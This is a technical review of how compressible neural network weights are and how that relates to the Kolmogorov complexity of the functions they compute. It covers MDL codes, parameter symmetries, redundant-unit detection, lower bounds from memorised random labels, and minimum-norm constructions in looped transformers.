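# Compressibility of neural network weights and the description length of the functions they compute

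## What can be described: the weights, the function or the behaviour on data?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions with simple nonlinear steps in between. Most of the multipliers are adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers choose the architecture, which is the number of layers and how they connect. Training then adjusts the weights in small steps until the outputs fit a set of examples. A large language model has billions of weights and is stored on disk as little more than a list of them.

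The information in a network like that could be measured as the number of bits in its file, or as the length of the shortest program that does what the network does, which may be much smaller. Which measure matters depends on the purpose, and researchers studying why networks do well on examples they never saw in training have used both.

For a fixed architecture, the string of bits w that lists all the weights determines a function f_w, which assigns an output to every possible input. The map from w to f_w is called the parameter-function map. Describing the string is different from describing the function, because several strings can give the same function. For example, swapping two units in the same hidden layer, along with all their connections, changes w but not f_w. A third, less demanding option is to describe only the network's behaviour on particular inputs, up to some tolerated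 error.

A toy network in *Searching for Neural Networks with Low Kolmogorov Complexity* (Piepenbrock and Brugman, 2020) shows the difference between describing the weights, the function and the behaviour on data. The network has 100 inputs, each 0 or 1, and 100 weights. It multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the results. Its task is to count how many inputs are 1, and it does this correctly for every combination of inputs only if all the weights equal 1. At 16 bits per weight, w is 1,600 bits long, but "a hundred ones" is enough to describe it. The function can be described as "count the ones". Piepenbrock and Brugman supplied just three training examples, so someone who already has the inputs for those examples and needs only the right answers can write down three counts at 7 bits each. This 21-bit list doesn't give the answer for any other example.

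Researchers sometimes mean different things by "compression". *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out that some measure how far a network's weights compress, others measure how far its internal representations do (the patterns of activity that an input produces inside the network), and the two traditions have developed separately.

### The shortest program

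The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then halts. A string of 10,000 ones has low complexity because a one-line loop prints it. The first n binary digits of π also have low complexity, because a fixed program can print them given n, and writing n takes only about log₂ n bits. Partly regular strings have intermediate complexity. If a coin lands heads with probability p, a record of n tosses has complexity of about n·H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008, *Algorithmic Information Theory*). For p = 0.2, this is roughly 0.72 bits per toss.

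The complexity K(f) of a function f is the length of the shortest program that outputs f(x) when given any input x. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) defines it this way for functions whose inputs and outputs can be written as finite strings, which covers digital text and images. The program does not have to contain any weights or resemble a neural network. If no program computes f, K(f) is infinite.

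The invariance theorem limits how much the complexity of x depends on the choice of programming language. For any two general-purpose languages, the two complexities differ by at most a constant C that does not depend on x. To prove this for Java and Lisp, we can put a Java interpreter written in Lisp in front of the shortest Java program that prints x. The result is a Lisp program that prints x and is longer than the Java program only by the size of the interpreter. Swapping the languages gives the bound in the other direction. The same argument works for functions.

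The constant is still a weakness. It can run to many thousands of bits, and someone could design a language in which one particular network is a built-in, single-letter command. A claim that an object has a complexity of 5,312 bits therefore means very little on its own. A difference between two complexities is meaningful when it is much larger than the length of any reasonable interpreter, and for networks with billions of weights the differences can be that large.

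A worse problem is that no program can compute K. Suppose a program could return the complexity of any string. Then a slightly longer program could take a number m, go through all strings in order, and print the first one whose complexity is at least m. This program and its input together need about 2 log₂ m + c bits, where c is a constant and the factor of 2 leaves more than enough room to mark where m ends. So the printed string has complexity at least m but also at most 2 log₂ m + c, which is impossible when m is large.

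Upper bounds are still easy to find. The length of any program that prints x is one, and so is the length of the output of a file compressor such as gzip plus the length of the decompressor. But nobody has a general way to tell how far such a bound lies above the true value, so failing to find a short description of an object doesn't show that the object is complex, although finding one proves that it is simple.

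Most strings have no short description. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ programs shorter than n−k bits. Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one string in 2ᵏ can shrink by more than k bits. For k = 20 that is under one in a million, the figure Grünwald gives in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*. He adds that one must choose the description method before seeing the string. Otherwise, one could devise a code that represents that string by the single bit 1.

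### Codes, probabilities and the two-part message

When someone sends several items in a row, the receiver must be able to tell where each one ends. A prefix-free code makes this possible because no codeword is the beginning of another. With a = 0, b = 10 and c = 11, every message has a single reading. If c were 01 instead, 010 could mean either "ab" or "ca".

Short codewords are a scarce resource in such a code. If L(x) is the length of the codeword for x, then the sum of 2^(−L(x)) over all x can be at most 1, and any set of lengths that respects this limit belongs to some prefix-free code. This is Kraft's inequality. Probabilities also sum to at most 1, so code lengths and probabilities are two notations for one thing. For any probability distribution P there is a code with

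L(x) = −log₂ P(x),

give or take the rounding to whole bits. Likely items get short codewords. The little code above corresponds to probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and if the three letters really occur at those rates, it costs 1.5 bits per letter, which no other code can beat.

If they occur at other rates, the sender pays extra. Say each letter turns up a third of the time. The same code now costs 1.67 bits per letter on average, against about 1.58 for the best possible code on long messages. The difference, roughly 0.08 bits, is the KL divergence between the two distributions. In general, when the items follow P and the code was built for Q, the expected surcharge is

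KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ ( P(x) / Q(x) ).

The minimum description length (MDL) principle applies these ideas to learning. Any regularity in data can be used to compress it, so one should prefer the model that compresses the data most, counting the bits needed to describe the model itself. The simplest version is a two-part code, which uses L(H) bits to describe a hypothesis H, then L(D|H) bits to encode the data D with the help of H. Grünwald's standard example is fitting a curve to n points. A polynomial of degree n−1 can pass through every point and leave no errors to encode, but its coefficients take many bits to describe. A straight line takes few bits but leaves large errors. A polynomial of intermediate degree usually gives the shortest total description.

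For a network, picture a sender who knows the inputs and the correct labels, and a receiver who has only the inputs. The sender transmits the weights and then whatever the receiver still needs to reconstruct the labels:

total bits = L(w) − log₂ p(labels | inputs; f_w).

The term on the right is the usual training loss for a classifier, expressed in bits. The term L(w) is the weight code length, and it depends on a code for weights that sender and receiver agreed on beforehand. This dependence is the scheme's main weakness, because the same w can have a short description under one code and a very long one under another. Grünwald notes that the basic two-part version of MDL gives no clear guidance on which code to choose.

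Engineers reduce L(w) in several ways. Pruning sets many weights to zero, so the code only has to specify the remaining ones. Quantization stores weights at lower precision, for example with 4 bits each instead of 16. Entropy coding gives more common stored values shorter codewords, with lengths of about −log₂ P bits.

### Why the weights must have finite precision

This report assumes throughout that each weight has a fixed, finite number of bits, so w is a finite string. This is always true on actual hardware, but mathematical work on networks often uses real-valued weights, and the theory fails for those. A real number has infinitely many digits. Programs are finite strings, so there are far fewer programs than real numbers, and almost every real number has no finite description. K(w) would therefore be infinite for nearly every network.

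The function a network computes may also have no finite description. The digits of one real weight can encode an infinite table of answers, including answers to questions that no program can settle, and a network able to read those digits one after another would compute something that no program computes. Balcázar, Gavaldà and Siegelmann (1997) studied this in recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back into themselves and can run for any number of steps. They showed that the power of such a network depends on the complexity of its real-valued weights, which a count of the weights does not measure, and that allowing more complex weights yields a strict hierarchy of ever larger classes of solvable problems.

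Real-valued outputs are a smaller problem. One can define K(f) as the length of the shortest program that computes f to any desired precision, given as an extra input. Shaw and colleagues instead restrict the outputs to rational numbers, because they consider that the general case requires much more theory for little practical benefit.

### Early history

Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at this measure of complexity independently, in publications between 1960 and 1966. Solomonoff was interested in prediction, and his 1964 paper contained the idea that the ultimate model of some data is the shortest program that prints them. Jorma Rissanen began to develop MDL in 1978. According to Grünwald, Kolmogorov's paper had inspired Rissanen, who did not know of Solomonoff's at the time. Chris Wallace and David Boulton had published a method closely related to MDL ten years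 earlier, without having heard of Kolmogorov complexity.

In 1993 Hinton and van Camp applied the two-part message to neural networks in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*. They noticed that weight decay, a common training trick, is already a crude form of it. Weight decay adds a penalty proportional to the square of each weight. If sender and receiver agree on a bell curve centred on zero as the distribution of the weights, then −log₂ P(w) also grows with the square of the weight, so the penalty is a code length. But this code sends every weight to the same fine precision, which Hinton and van Camp called "a terrible waste of bits", since a network may work just as well when some of its weights are only roughly right.

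Their remedy was to send noisy weights. After training, the sender has a distribution Q of acceptable values for a weight and uses random bits to pick one. Sending that value precisely, with a code built for the agreed distribution P, takes many bits. But once the receiver also has the labels, he can rerun the training procedure, recover Q, and work out which random bits the sender used. Because the message also conveys these random bits, their number can be subtracted from its length. The resulting length is KL(Q‖P) on average, which is small for a weight that tolerates a lot of noise.

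Schmidhuber (1997), in *Discovering Neural Nets with Low Kolmogorov Complexity and High Generalization Capability*, searched directly for short programs that print a network's weights, instead of designing a code for the weights by hand. Because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, he used Leonid Levin's version, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. The search gives short programs more time than long ones.

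The counting network described earlier is one of Schmidhuber's test problems. In their reproduction, Piepenbrock and Brugman used a small machine with 13 instructions. After 74 program runs, the search had found two four-number programs that fit all three training examples. One of them is 1, 0, 2, 0. The 1 means "output the contents of the following address". That address is 0, which holds the 1 itself, so the machine outputs a 1. The 2 means "jump", and the 0 after it sends the machine back to address 0. The loop runs until all 100 weights are in place, which takes 201 steps. The network then counts correctly on every input. Ordinary training has difficulty with this problem because it adjusts a weight only when the corresponding input is 1 in some example, and three examples may leave many weights unchanged.

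The result is lovely, but the problem was almost ideal for the method. The number of candidate programs grows exponentially with their length, and Schmidhuber wrote that much work remained before large-scale use became feasible.

### A large file with a short description

Before training starts, software sets a network's weights using a pseudorandom generator, a fixed procedure that expands one short number, the seed, into a long stream of numbers that look random. For a network with a billion 16-bit weights, the resulting file is 2 GB. The starting weights are all roughly similar in size, which makes some of their leading bits predictable, so a file compressor can save a little space there, but it can't compress the rest. Yet the seed and a few lines of code can regenerate the whole file exactly. Even including the generator's source code, K(w) is only thousands of bits, compared with 16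 billion in the file. A 64-bit seed can produce at most 2⁶⁴ of the 2^16,000,000,000 possible files. If the random numbers had come from a physical source such as electrical noise, almost certainly no program much shorter than the compressed file would reproduce the weights, even though the compressor would shrink that file by the same small amount as the pseudorandom one.

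## Why does a short weight description bound the function's complexity in only one direction?

If a short program can print a network's weights, then a slightly longer one can compute the network's function, because running a network takes only standard code. For a network with weights w,

K(f_w) ≤ K(w) + K(architecture) + O(1),

where O(1) stands for a constant that is the same for all networks.

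The proof uses an interpreter, a program that takes an architecture, a list of weights w and an input x, and computes the network's output. We attach the shortest program that prints the architecture and the shortest program that prints w. If both come from a prefix-free code, the interpreter can separate them. Together, the three programs compute f_w(x) for every x, so K(f_w) is at most their combined length. The constant in the bound is the length of the interpreter, which is a few pages of code.

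K(w) is uncomputable, so in practice L(w) plus the length of the decoder can be used in its place. For the billion-weight network generated from a 64-bit seed, the inequality limits the function's complexity to a few thousand bits, however irregular the outputs look.

For most networks the upper bound is much higher. Suppose engineers quantize a model with 7 billion weights from 16 bits per weight to 2. The file shrinks from 14 GB to 1.75 GB, which is small for that many weights. But 1.75 GB is still 14 billion bits, as much as the plain text of more than a thousand novels, and the inequality allows the function to be that complex.

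Quantization also changes the weights, so the upper bound applies to the compressed network's function, which may differ from the original. On a fixed set of inputs, a list of corrections can easily account for the difference. If the two networks sort 10,000 images into ten classes and disagree on 100 of them, the list takes about 1,100 bits. Over all possible inputs, the list could be astronomically long, in which case the short file gives no useful bound on the original function's complexity.

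### Bits that the function does not need

The reverse bound fails because K(w) can be much larger than K(f_w). Suppose a network has 1,000 different hidden units in one layer. Randomly shuffling them, along with their connections, leaves the function unchanged, but the weight file now records a random order. There are 1000! possible orders, and log₂(1000!) is about 8,529. By the counting argument for strings, fewer than one order in a million gives a w with complexity below 8,509 bits, even if the function is trivial.

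That is a small loss for a layer of this size. With 100 inputs and one output, each unit has 100 incoming weights, a bias (a constant added to its input) and an outgoing weight. At 16 bits per number, the layer takes 1.6 million bits, and the order of the units accounts for half a percent of them.

Cancelling units can waste far more. Give two units the same 100 random incoming weights and the same bias, then set their outgoing weights to a and −a. For every input, one unit adds exactly what the other subtracts, so the pair adds nothing to the function. It still adds about 1,600 random bits to K(w), all from the first unit's incoming weights, since the second unit's are a copy. (On real hardware, rounding can leave a small remainder unless the software adds the two products to each other first.) A layer of 500 such pairs contains 800,000 random bits and outputs zero for every input. Since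 a wider layer has room for more pairs, K(f) alone gives no upper bound on K(w).

An even simpler example is a network whose last-layer weights are all zero. Its output is constant, so a million random 16-bit weights in the earlier layers add about 16 million bits to K(w) without affecting the function. K(f) could still be closely linked to the best weights that compute f, and *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) relates K(f) to the smallest possible norm of those weights.

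These examples are contrived, but in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026) determined how much redundancy every ReLU network of a given design has. ReLU units pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Besides being reordered, these units can be rescaled. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the function unchanged.

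Deng and colleagues bounded how many functions it takes to approximate everything the architecture can compute, to within a tolerance ε on every input. For S parameters and H hidden units, this number grows like ε^(−(S−H)) as ε shrinks, so each halving of ε adds S−H bits to the description of a function. In the example with 100 inputs and 1,000 hidden units, that is 101,001 bits, compared with 102,001 if every parameter added one bit. Reordering the hidden units also removes about 8,500 bits from the total, whatever the tolerance. The exponent S−H can't be made smaller, and reordering and rescaling are the only smooth enough transformations of the whole weight space that leave every function unchanged.

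So the symmetries that all these networks share shorten the description by about 1%, and most of the functions that the architecture can compute take nearly all the remaining bits to describe. But this counts each function once, and random weights may produce the simple functions far more often than their share of the total.

### Finding and removing redundant units

Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters*, studied how to find redundancy in particular weights. The networks are small, with one input, one output and one layer of h hidden units that use the function tanh, an S-shaped curve rising from −1 to 1. They compute

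f(x) = d + Σ aᵢ tanh(bᵢx + cᵢ),

where unit i has incoming weight bᵢ, bias cᵢ and outgoing weight aᵢ. The results extend to several inputs and outputs.

Sussmann had proved in 1992 that a network with fewer units can compute exactly the same function if and only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- A unit has a = 0, so it contributes nothing.
- A unit has b = 0, so it contributes the constant a·tanh(c), which can move into d.
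- Two units have the same b and the same c. One unit can replace them, with the sum of their outgoing weights.
- Two units have opposite b and opposite c. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), one unit can replace them, with the difference of their outgoing weights.

Farrugia-Roberts turned these conditions into an algorithm that finds the smallest equivalent network. Here is a network with d = 1 and six hidden units to try it on:

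| Unit | a | b | c | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 tanh(2) ≈ 2.89 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 tanh(x − 1) |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −tanh(x − 1) |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | −1 | 5 tanh(x − 1) |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 tanh(2x + 3) |
| 6 | 4 | −2 | −3 | −4 tanh(2x + 3) |

The algorithm removes unit 1 and raises d to about 3.89. It then flips the signs of all three numbers in units 3 and 6, so that every b is positive, and sorts the units by b and c. This puts matching units next to each other, and the algorithm adds their outgoing weights. Units 2, 3 and 4 merge into one with outgoing weight 2 − 1 + 5 = 6. Units 5 and 6 merge into one with outgoing weight 0, which the algorithm deletes. This leaves f(x) = 3.89 + 6 tanh(x − 1), with one hidden unit and 4 parameters instead of six units and 19 parameters. Sorting is the slowest step, so the running time grows as h log h.

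The number of units left at the end is the rank of the original weights, in this case 1. A low rank means a few numbers are enough to specify the function, but a high rank doesn't mean the function is complex. For example, suppose 1,000 units have a = 1, c = 0 and incoming weights 1, 2, 3, ..., 1,000. None of Sussmann's conditions holds, so the rank is 1,000, yet "add up tanh(kx) for k from 1 to 1,000" describes the function completely.

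Exact redundancy is also rare, since real-valued weights picked at random have zero probability of meeting any of the four conditions. Without such redundancy, the only other weights that compute the same function are those obtained by reordering units or flipping their signs, as Farrugia-Roberts recalls in a companion paper, *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (2023). For 1,000 units, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ · 1000! equivalent settings, so specifying one of them wastes about 9,500 bits.

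Weights can still be close to redundant ones. Farrugia-Roberts defines the proximate rank as the lowest rank reachable by changing each parameter by at most ε. A greedy algorithm gives an upper bound on this rank. The algorithm discards units whose incoming weight is within ε of zero, groups units with similar b and c, and then discards groups whose combined outgoing weight is close enough to zero.

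The bound is not always tight. Suppose ε = 0.1 and two units both have a = 1 and c = 1, but b = 1 in the first and b = 1.15 in the second. The greedy algorithm keeps them separate because their incoming weights differ by 0.15, which is more than ε. But moving both incoming weights to 1.075 changes each by only 0.075 and makes the units identical, so the proximate rank is 1, while the algorithm returns 2.

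No fast algorithm is likely to avoid such errors in all cases. Farrugia-Roberts proved that deciding whether the proximate rank is at most r is NP-complete. A fast algorithm for this problem would also give fast algorithms for thousands of others that seem hard, and none exists unless P = NP.

The proof uses the problem of deciding whether r squares of side 2ε, with sides parallel to the axes, can cover a given set of points in a plane. We shift the points so that every coordinate is at least 2ε, then build a hidden unit for each point, with the point's coordinates as b and c and an outgoing weight of 2ε. Changes of at most ε can't bring any incoming weight to zero or make units cancel, so only merging units can lower the rank. A group of units can merge exactly when one square covers their points. A method for bounding proximate rank would therefore solve the covering problem, which is NP-complete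 because one can lay out points in the pattern of a logic circuit so that a small enough cover exists only if some input makes the circuit output "true".

Such networks are pathological, and Farrugia-Roberts warns against drawing broad conclusions from the result. Clustering data points is also hard in the worst case, yet simple methods often do it well in practice. It is less clear whether training tends to produce weights of low proximate rank. Casper and colleagues found in 2021 that many units in trained networks had weak or correlated outputs and that removing or merging them did little damage, which suggests that it may. But a high proximate rank doesn't prove that a network is hard to compress, because two networks can compute similar functions with very different weights.

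### Redundancy across layers

Deeper networks have more ways to change weights without changing the function. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) describes four. A unit may never receive a positive input and so always output zero. Two units in neighbouring layers may never be active for the same input, which makes the weight between them irrelevant. A later layer may give the same output for inputs that an earlier layer distinguished. Finally, a layer's outputs may all lie in a lower-dimensional subspace, so the next layer's weights can vary in some directions without changing its output.

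To see how common this is, Grigsby and colleagues generated 5,000 random untrained networks of each size and estimated how many independent ways tiny weight changes could alter the function. At depth 4, this number reached its maximum in 25% of networks of width 5 and 66% of those of width 15. At depth 6, it did so in only 1% and 5%. The experiment covered only tiny networks and did not follow them through training.

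Grillo and Montúfar (2026) proved in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* that the maximum is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units for every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer. They also showed that a deep network can have free weights even when no unit can be removed.

The construction uses two units in the last hidden layer that are active for every input. A ReLU unit passes on positive values unchanged, so this pair applies the matrix W to its input and then the matrix V to the result. Replacing W by MW and V by VM⁻¹, for any invertible 2×2 matrix M close to the identity, leaves the product VW and the function unchanged. M contains four adjustable numbers, and ordinary rescaling accounts for only two of them. A method that looks only for units to delete would miss the other two.

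Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, give a full account of when two deep ReLU networks compute the same function. Writing ρ for the ReLU function, they give the example

ρ(1 − ρ(1 − x)) = ρ(x) − ρ(x − 1).

Both sides limit x to the range from 0 to 1, but the left side is a network with two hidden layers and the right side has only one, so changes within a single layer can never turn one into the other. Zhang and Bölcskei translate networks into formulas of Łukasiewicz logic, where a statement can have any truth value between 0 and 1. Apart from some degenerate cases, two networks agree on all inputs between 0 and 1 exactly when finitely many applications of the logic's axioms turn one formula into the other. This theorem does not by itself identify which of the equivalent networks has the shortest description.

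All these results require the same output for every input in some continuous range. The weights have more freedom to change if the outputs only need to stay the same on a particular dataset. In networks trained on images of handwritten digits, Lanzillotta and Hofmann found in *Flat oceans* (2026) that 16–64% of the dimensions of the second and third layers could change without affecting, to first order, the outputs on the data.

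### What can bound the function's complexity from below?

Finding redundancy in the weights lowers the upper bound on K(f) but never gives a lower bound. A lower bound requires knowing that the function contains information that no shorter program could generate.

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images. Suppose every training label is replaced with one chosen uniformly at random from the ten classes. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that ordinary architectures can still be trained to give the assigned label for every training image.

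Anyone who has the images and a program for f can now recover the whole list of labels by running the program on each image in turn. So

K(labels | images) ≤ K(f) + O(1),

where the left side is the length of the shortest program that prints the labels when it gets the images for free. There are 10^50,000 possible lists, and log₂(10^50,000) is about 166,100. Fewer than one list in a million has a complexity more than 20 bits below this. The function of the trained network therefore almost certainly has a complexity of at least about 166,000 bits, or 21 kB, minus a constant. Because K(f) is also a lower bound on K(w) plus the architecture and interpreter, no compression method can get the network's weights much below 21 kB either, unless it changes some of the memorised labels.

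The lower bound on the function's complexity may be far below the upper bound. If the network has a million 16-bit weights, its file contains 16 million bits, nearly a hundred times the lower bound.

The function's description length still has a lower bound when the network memorises only some of the labels. If the network gets 90% of them right, a list of corrections for the other 5,000 images takes about 39,300 bits, so the function must supply the remaining 127,000 or so. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a general version for models that output probabilities. For any description from which a fixed program can calculate the model's output probabilities to any desired precision, the description's length plus the model's loss in bits is at least K(outputs | inputs), up to logarithmic terms.

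Suzuki and Wang conclude from this that an AI system that performs well in a complex environment can't have an explanation that is both short and completely faithful. The inequality is sound, but it supports this conclusion only if the correct outputs are complex enough given the inputs. Nobody knows how complex the true CIFAR-10 labels are in this sense. Given the images, the labels are far from random, and a short program might predict them all. Suzuki and Wang suggest that language is complex enough because computers wrote poor text until models became large. That is weak evidence, because programmers may have missed a short program that writes well.

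The 21 kB floor for random labels depends on how the labels were generated. Experimenters usually use a pseudorandom generator rather than a physical source such as a die. The list of labels then has a short description, as seeded weights do, and the floor no longer applies, although the training run and the finished network may look the same.

A mathematician who examined the network could not prove that its function's complexity exceeds a certain level. Chaitin showed that for any system of axioms that proves only true statements, there is a number L such that no proof from those axioms shows K(s) > L for any particular string s.

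The argument resembles the one that K is uncomputable. If such proofs existed for L = 100,000, a program could go through all possible proofs in order, check each one, stop at the first valid proof that some string s has K(s) > 100,000, and print s. A proof checker for the standard axioms of set theory fits comfortably within 100,000 bits, so the whole program would be shorter than that, yet it would print a string proved to have no program that short. Since the axioms prove only true statements, no such proof exists. The same argument applies to networks, using a program that searches for a proof that K(f_w) > 100,000 for some listed weights w and then runs that network.

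This does not conflict with the random-label argument. We can prove that at least 999,999 in every million possible lists of labels have a complexity above 166,000 bits. Whoever rolled the die can therefore be confident that their list does too, although they can't prove it for that list. Someone who has only the images, the labels and the network can't be as confident, because the labels might be 50,000 consecutive digits of π.

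## Do the two complexities agree for the best possible weights?

K(w) can exceed K(f) by any amount because w may contain random bits that don't affect f. The two could still agree for the best weights that compute f, depending on how "best" is defined.

If cheap means a low K(w), they agree almost automatically. Take an architecture with a finite number of possible inputs and weight settings, and suppose at least one setting computes f. A program can go through the settings in order, run each one on every input, compare the outputs with those of the shortest program for f, and print the first setting that matches everywhere. For the weights it prints,

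K(w) ≤ K(f) + K(architecture) + O(1),

because the program contains only a program for f, a description of the architecture and a few lines of search code. We already have the same inequality with K(w) and K(f) swapped, so for these weights the two differ by at most K(architecture) plus a constant.

This isn't much use in practice. For a network with only 1,000 bits of weights, the search might have to try 2¹⁰⁰⁰ settings, and K(w) is uncomputable anyway. The more interesting question is whether the two complexities still agree when we define the complexity of the weights as something we can measure, such as their size or their length under a fixed code.

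### The smallest possible norm

Let ‖w‖ₚᵖ be the sum of |wᵢ|ᵖ over all weights. Weight decay penalizes this sum with p = 2. In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Tiberiu Musat works out how small the sum can be for a network that computes f.

His theorem concerns looped transformers. A transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, works on a sequence of positions. Its attention layers copy information between positions. Its multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which consist of two weight matrices with ReLUs in between, process each position separately. A looped transformer applies the same layers again and again, and in Musat's version the sequence gains one blank position each time. The network therefore never runs out of time or memory, and with suitable weights it can simulate any program. Every weight must be a multiple of a fixed step δ and stay below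 a fixed maximum size, but the network may be as wide as necessary. For every f whose program halts on all inputs,

min ‖w‖ₚᵖ / δᵖ ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f).

The minimum is over all such networks that compute f, and ~ means that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1 as K(f) grows. Dividing by δᵖ makes a weight of the smallest non-zero size count as one unit. Larger weights count for more, so the left side is at least the number of non-zero weights.

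The proof turns networks into programs and programs into networks. To turn a network into a program, we list its non-zero weights. Let N be the norm in units of δᵖ, so there are at most N of them. We delete every unit whose incoming weights are all zero, which leaves matrices with at most about N rows and N columns. We then write down how many non-zero entries each row has, which takes O(N) bits in total, and the column of each entry, which takes log₂ N bits per entry. The values come last. We write a weight of 3δ as three marks, and since 3 is at most 3ᵖ, all the values together take only O(N) bits. With a fixed simulator attached, this list is a program for f, so

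K(f) ≤ N log₂ N + O(N).

Solving for N shows that it can't be much smaller than K(f)/log₂ K(f).

To turn a program into a network, Musat stores the program's n bits in the positions of the non-zero entries of a b × b matrix, where every entry is either 0 or δ. There are C(b², k) ways to choose which k of the b² entries are non-zero, and each gives a different matrix. We can number these matrices and use the one whose number is the program. Since C(b², k) is at least (b²/k)ᵏ, the matrix can hold at least k·log₂(b²/k) bits. Musat chooses b = n/(log₂ n)² and k = n/log₂(b²/n). For very large n, the position of each non-zero entry then stores about log₂ n bits.

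The network also has to read its own matrix. It has two counters, each a row of b units with a single unit switched on, which mark the current row and column. For the current column j, it computes

ReLU(Wᵢⱼ + δrᵢ − δ)

for every row i, where rᵢ is 1 in the current row and 0 in the others. In the current row this gives Wᵢⱼ, and everywhere else it gives 0 because Wᵢⱼ is at most δ. Each pass through the loop reads one entry and moves the counters on. Without a loop, the network would need separate machinery for each entry, but here about 11b weights can read the whole matrix. When the program is in place, a fixed simulator decodes it and runs it on the input.

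For the best possible weights, the two complexities agree, at least in the limit. Listing the non-zero weights of a minimum-norm network takes about N log₂ N bits, which equals K(f) to leading order. An ordinary sparse code achieves this length without using any other regularity in the weights.

### A program of a million bits

Even n = 1,000,000 is far from the limit. There, log₂ n is about 19.9, so b = 2,518 and the matrix has 6.3 million cells. This gives k ≈ 375,000, whereas n/log₂ n is about 50,000. The reader adds another 28,000 non-zero weights, and the network must run its loop 6.3 million times before it has loaded the program.

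Part of the excess comes from Musat's choice of b and k, which simplifies the proof but uses more weights than necessary. With b = 4,000, about 117,000 non-zero entries can hold a million bits. Adding the reader brings the total to 161,000 weights, still more than three times the leading term. With Musat's own choice, k is twice the leading term for a program of about 1.6 terabytes, and comes within 10% of it only at around 2³⁷⁷ bits, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

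Precision also increases the total in a way the formula doesn't show. About 9b of the reader's weights have size 1, each counting as 1/δᵖ units. With δ = 1/16 and p = 2, that is 256 units each, so the reader alone contributes about 5.8 million units, many times more than the program it reads. Its share of the total shrinks only like 1/log₂ n. Someone could probably design a reader that needs fewer units, but the theorem gives no useful estimate of the minimum norm for programs of realistic length.

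Musat also derives a result about training with weight decay. Suppose we choose f to minimize the training loss in bits plus λ times the smallest norm that computes f. With the right λ, this f compresses the data as well as the best two-part code that uses K(f) bits to describe the model, up to a factor that tends to 1. The right λ is the logarithm of the best total code length, so if that length is a million bits, λ should be about 20. We don't know the best length in advance, but a rough estimate is enough, since doubling it only raises λ from 20 to 21.

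### Codes that no other code can beat by much

Shaw and colleagues start from the code instead of the norm. They ask whether some two-part codes are good for every dataset. They call a two-part code universal if, for every dataset, its shortest message is at most a constant longer than the shortest message under any other two-part code. The constant can depend on the two codes but not on the data.

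A code is universal if, for every computable f, it has some hypothesis that computes f and costs at most K(f) plus a constant. Up to a constant, the length of its shortest message is then

min over f of [ K(f) − log₂ p(labels | inputs; f) ].

No single ordinary transformer can have such a code, because it has a fixed number of layers and a limited sequence length and so can't run programs that need more time or memory. Shaw and colleagues therefore consider a family of transformers of increasing size. Let R_t be the number of steps and R_s the number of memory cells that a program may use. A family of codes is asymptotically optimal if, for all values of R_t and R_s, its shortest message is at most a constant longer than the shortest message based on programs within these limits. The constant must not depend on the limits. As the limits increase, the family approaches a universal code.

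Shaw and colleagues prove that such families exist by constructing a transformer that emulates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. The number of layers is proportional to R_t. The program is in the prompt embeddings, which are R_s adjustable vectors placed before the real input, one for each cell of the program tape. The attention and MLP weights act as an interpreter and are the same for every program. Shaw and colleagues generate them with ALTA, their compiler from symbolic programs to transformer weights. The code uses ℓ bits to encode the weights that represent a program of length ℓ, and it has no codeword for weights outside this construction.

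This makes the proof easy, but such a code is useless for ordinary training, where practically every weight setting would have an infinite description length. A second construction avoids this problem by using the noisy weights of Hinton and van Camp. The sender and receiver agree on a mixture of several bell curves as the weight distribution, which allows any weight values. All layers share one set of weights, so extra steps add nothing to the description. Program cells that aren't in use follow the agreed distribution, so they add nothing either. The total length is again ℓ plus a constant, and one can try to minimize it with standard training software.

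Shaw and colleagues also calculated the number of bits that simpler codes would need. The table gives upper bounds, ignoring constants, for a network that runs a program of length ℓ.

| Quantized weights | Prompt only as long as the program | Same weights in every layer | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | ℓ + log R_s |
| no | yes | yes | O(ℓ) + log R_s |
| no | no | yes | O(R_s) |
| no | no | no | O(R_s) + O(R_t) |

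For a 10,000-bit program in a transformer with room for a million bits, a code with all three features needs about 10,020 bits plus the constant. The extra 20 bits give the length of the prompt. Without quantization, the code needs at least 160,000 bits if each program cell holds a single 16-bit number. If it also includes the unused part of the prompt, it needs at least 16 million bits. The last row is close to how an ordinary model file works, with separate weights for every layer, and its code length depends on the size of the network rather than the program.

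The bound also depends on where the program is stored. To put it in the MLP matrices instead of the prompt, Shaw and colleagues would have to make both dimensions of the matrices grow in proportion to ℓ. The number of weights, and therefore the bound, would then grow like ℓ², so a 10,000-bit program would take on the order of 100 million weights. These matrices are very regular, but the usual engineering method of replacing a large matrix with the product of two thin ones doesn't work, because their rank also grows in proportion to ℓ.

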